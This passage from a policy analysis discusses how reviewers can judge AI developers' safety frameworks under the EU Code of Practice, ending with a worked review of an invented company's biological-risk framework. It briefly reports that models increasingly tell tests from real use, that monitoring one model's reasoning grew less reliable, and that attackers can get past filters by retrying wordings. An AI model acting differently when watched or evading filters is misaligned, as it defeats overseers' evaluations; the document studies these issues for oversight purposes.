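The best basis in the Code for this criterion is the requirement that developers' Model Reports compare a model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when evaluators have drawn out its full capabilities (Samwald et al.). A framework reviewer can ask for the same comparison at each tier, covering what an attacker could do with an unprotected model and how much of that they could still do with the promised safeguards in place.

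Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Vanschoren (2025), whose *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* was an outside study for the Commission's research centre, describes safety benchmarks as still under development and warns that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators may miss dangerous capabilities.

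These problems make it hard to prove that safeguards are sufficient, but a reviewer can often show that they are insufficient. If a tester gets past a filter in an afternoon, the company's argument for relying on that filter has failed, even though nobody knows the exact probability of an attack.

### Looking ahead and reviewing again

Measure 1.3 already requires adequacy assessments to look 12 months ahead. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A framework written for the earlier agents could have been badly out of date by its first annual review.

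A reviewer can test a company's plan without an accurate forecast of AI progress. They can take the company's own estimate, assume that progress is twice as fast, and check whether the safeguards would still be ready. This is useful because forecasts are often wrong, and a company might object to being judged on one. The AI Office may find it hard to do this well. In July 2025 the Code's chairs warned, in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, that nobody at the Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

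A review also needs repeating when the framework changes, which the Code does not expressly require. A company could pass a review in March and loosen a threshold in April. Under Measure 1.3, it would have to reassess the framework's adequacy only if it had reasonable grounds to think the change had materially undermined that adequacy. A safer rule would require a new review of any part of the framework in which an edit weakens a threshold, a safeguard or a commitment to stop.

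Incidents are an important trigger for a review, but outsiders cannot rely on hearing about them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software repository. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

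Frequent reviews could take staff away from other safety work. The Code's recital on proportionality could help limit this, since signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. For example, a change to the cyber tiers would require a new review of the cyber section and anything that depends on it, but the rest of the last review could be kept.

### Comparing developers

*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) argues that requirements should be clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret results from an outside evaluator in another. The same clarity would help the AI Office compare companies. Without it, two developers could both report "moderate" cyber capability when one means two-hour tasks and the other means eight-hour tasks.

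Comparing companies has limits, because they may all copy the same test and share its blind spots, or lower their standards together. A reviewer should therefore use comparisons to find outliers and ask for an explanation, and should never pass a company just because it is close to the industry average.

### Would a public taxonomy expose weak frameworks?

Martino Lena proposed in November 2026 that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make value judgements. The taxonomy could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it. The Office could then see which positions are common and which companies are consistent outliers, and could challenge their choices. She wants the next revision of the Code to introduce this.

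Her main example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document on the model's capabilities and safety. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a capability test, the evaluators do not know whether it could have completed it. By her account, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that Astra could do the task but declined. This risks overstating what Astra can do, while counting refusals as failures would risk missing a real danger. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible, but objects that the system card does not identify it as a value judgement.

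She also describes a harder case from the same document. OpenAI found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability.

The taxonomy would disclose both choices, but a reviewer could not tell from either entry whether OpenAI's framework was adequate. The first entry would reveal no weakness, because counting refusals as successes is the cautious option. The second would show that OpenAI had accepted a loss of oversight, but the reviewer would still need a standard for how much loss is too much. Comparing companies to find outliers would not help if they had all made the same lenient choice.

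Martino Lena thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic when the technology moves so fast, and wants regulators to specify which choices developers must justify, even if they do not specify what a good justification is. That would make the choices easier to contest. To expose inadequate frameworks, though, each justification would also need to state how the result would have changed under the main alternative. A reviewer could then see, for example, that a model stays below a tier only because its developer made the lenient assumption that refusals count as failures.

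Companies might fill such a taxonomy with boilerplate, especially if it had hundreds of entries. Limiting the taxonomy to choices that could change a model's tier or whether the model is released would keep it manageable. Before the Code is revised, the AI Office could start by requesting the records of key decisions that signatories already have to keep.

### Fixed thresholds or flexible standards?

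The Code's drafters made the third draft more flexible by removing key performance indicators and asking developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk (Lexis+, 2025). Such decisions are difficult because rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks, according to the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote.

Vanschoren notes that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may get around them. A company's models could stay below a fixed threshold while becoming dangerous in a way the benchmark does not test.

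But a company is most likely to loosen a flexible standard when it most wants to release a model. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to set each threshold before testing and keep it until a stated date, revising it early only to make it stricter or to correct a demonstrated error. The Code's chairs recommended something similar for the Code itself, with regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

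How firm a threshold should be also depends on the risk. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity as a "quite mature" field for safety benchmarks, but says evaluations of harmful manipulation are at an early stage. The Code requires measurable tiers for both. For manipulation, a developer could set a provisional tier, supplement it with expert judgement and plan to replace it as better tests appear.

### Quantitative limits or qualitative tiers?

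Stelling and colleagues favour risk tolerances that include probabilities, while the Code lets developers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

If developers state the risks they accept as numbers, reviewers can calculate the combined risk. Suppose 15 developers each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 14 per cent. Each developer could call its own risk "very low", but reviewers could not calculate the combined risk from those descriptions.

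The objection is that any such number would be largely guesswork. A company could choose one that justified its plans, and its apparent precision would make it look scientific. Reviewers should therefore ask for numbers for things people can measure, such as how often testers defeat a safeguard or how long a model can work without help. For the probability of a catastrophe, giving a wide range and stating the assumptions behind it is more honest than giving a single figure.

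A qualitative tier can still be strict if people can observe whether a model has reached it. For example, two evaluators could test whether a model "can take a novice through every step of a restricted laboratory procedure" and would probably agree, even though the criterion contains no number. They would have much more trouble agreeing on whether a model poses a "severe risk".

### What if the whole industry falls short?

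The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) thinks the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard far above current industry practice. A developer could therefore match its competitors and still fail to meet it.

The Code's definition of the state of the art supports this reading, because it goes beyond the industry's best practice and does not limit relevant governance practices to those of AI companies. If banks and nuclear operators have better ways to keep risk managers independent of the people they check, a reviewer could reasonably include those methods.

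A framework could pass the state-of-the-art test and still be inadequate, because the test compares methods, while the Code's stated purpose for frameworks is to ensure that risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, using the best available safeguards does not entitle a developer to proceed if the model's risks remain unacceptable.

Developers can meet this requirement by giving up some products until the science improves, although they may say it is impossible. Doing so could be very expensive, but the Code allows cheaper alternatives where they work, such as limiting access to vetted users. A reviewer can use the state-of-the-art test to catch companies that lag behind, but has to judge the remaining risk separately.

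### How much should companies publish?

Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks serve companies' internal work better than outside accountability, partly because discretionary language leaves regulators little to verify. A published verdict without reasons would also leave outsiders little to verify. To check a review, they need the standard the reviewer used, the evidence for each main conclusion, the important value judgements and the changes the reviewer required.

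Some evidence, such as a list of prompts that defeat a filter, would help attackers if published. The questions in a biological test could be dangerous in themselves, and future models might train on published questions, which would make the test useless. Companies can publish the number of questions, how they scored the answers and the results, while giving the questions only to the AI Office and vetted evaluators.

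Disclosing an unrepaired weakness informs the public that a model's safeguards are inadequate, but it can also help people who want to misuse the model. A short delay with a fixed end date gives the company time to repair the weakness. If it cannot, it should restrict the model rather than rely on secrecy.

A company could use the Code's exception for sensitive commercial information too broadly, so the AI Office should compare the public summary with the full framework and ask the company to explain any important omissions.

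### Consequences and false comfort

A review has little value if it changes nothing. If a company ignores a serious gap, the AI Office can ask for documents and then test the model, an escalation that Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes.

Edwin Weijdema of Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty. But a company that expects harsh treatment may hide problems. If an honest review is negative, the best consequence is therefore a deadline for fixing the problems, with restrictions on the model in the meantime if the risk requires it. Penalties should follow if the company misses the deadline or conceals what it found.

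After a favourable review, customers may take "adequate" to mean that a model is safe, even though the reviewer examined only the framework. The company may also become less alert, and a regulator may hesitate to contradict the review.

Reviewers can make their conclusions harder to use as advertising by narrowing them. A reviewer could write, "We found the safeguards for biological risk adequate for models released before June, assuming that their scores stay below 50 per cent. We did not test the company's protection against theft." This is less useful for advertising than the word "adequate" alone, but customers can see what the reviewer checked. Abolishing reviews would not solve the problem, since companies would still advertise their frameworks.

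### A worked review

The following extract comes from an invented company's framework. All the figures are invented too.

> **Biological risk.** We test models with 100 questions on solving laboratory problems. A model reaches Tier 2 at 60 per cent, the average score of professional virologists, because below that level it is less useful than an expert. As a safety margin, we apply Tier 2 safeguards from 55 per cent. Our best model, now on sale, scores 48 per cent, so its risk is acceptable. At Tier 2, a filter will block 90 per cent of harmful requests, which makes the risk acceptable. Scores have risen by 18 points a year, so we expect to reach Tier 2 in about eight months, though progress could be faster. When a model reaches 55 per cent, we will start building the filter, which will take three months. The Chief Risk Officer decides which tier a model is in.

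A reviewer who checks only the form of the extract would pass it, because it has a measurable tier that the model has not reached, a reason for the threshold, a safety margin, a safeguard, a forecast with its assumption, and a named decision-maker.

A reviewer who applied the nine criteria would first look at how the company scored the test. The model answered 48 questions correctly and 35 incorrectly, and refused 17. The company counted the refusals as wrong answers, but the extract does not mention this.

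| Treatment of the 17 refusals | Score | Result under the company's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 48 per cent | No extra safeguards |
| Leave them out | 58 per cent | Tier 2 safeguards required |
| Count them as right | 65 per cent | Tier 2 reached |

The finding of acceptable risk therefore depends on an undisclosed value judgement. Had the reviewer compared the company with OpenAI, which made the opposite choice for Astra, they would have had a reason to ask about it. The company can settle most of the uncertainty by testing a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse. If that version gets 11 of the 17 questions right, its score is 59 per cent, just below Tier 2 but above the level at which the company promised to apply its safeguards.

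The safeguard is also too weak. If each harmful request has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten wordings has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The true figure could be higher or lower, because real attempts are not independent and attackers learn from failure. But blocking 90 per cent of single requests does not show that the filter would stop someone who keeps trying.

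The timetable fails as well. At 59 per cent and 18 points a year, the company is about three weeks from Tier 2, and the filter takes three months to build. The model on sale already needs a safeguard that does not exist. The reviewer should find the section inadequate, and the company could cure it with this text:

> We test a version of each model that we have trained not to refuse, and publish how we score the answers. At a score of 55 per cent or higher, we offer a model only if outside testers fail to obtain help with a complete restricted procedure in 1,000 hours of attempts. We suspend accounts that repeatedly make harmful requests. We start building safeguards at least six months before we will need them under our fastest forecast. If they are not ready, we withhold the model or block its use for advanced biology. We review this section whenever we change it, a safeguard fails or a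 score rises by five points.

The company would still have to explain why 1,000 hours reflects the effort it expects from attackers, and the reviewer might ask for more. Changing the text is also not enough for the model already on sale. The company has to block that model's use for advanced biology or withdraw it until it passes the test by outsiders.
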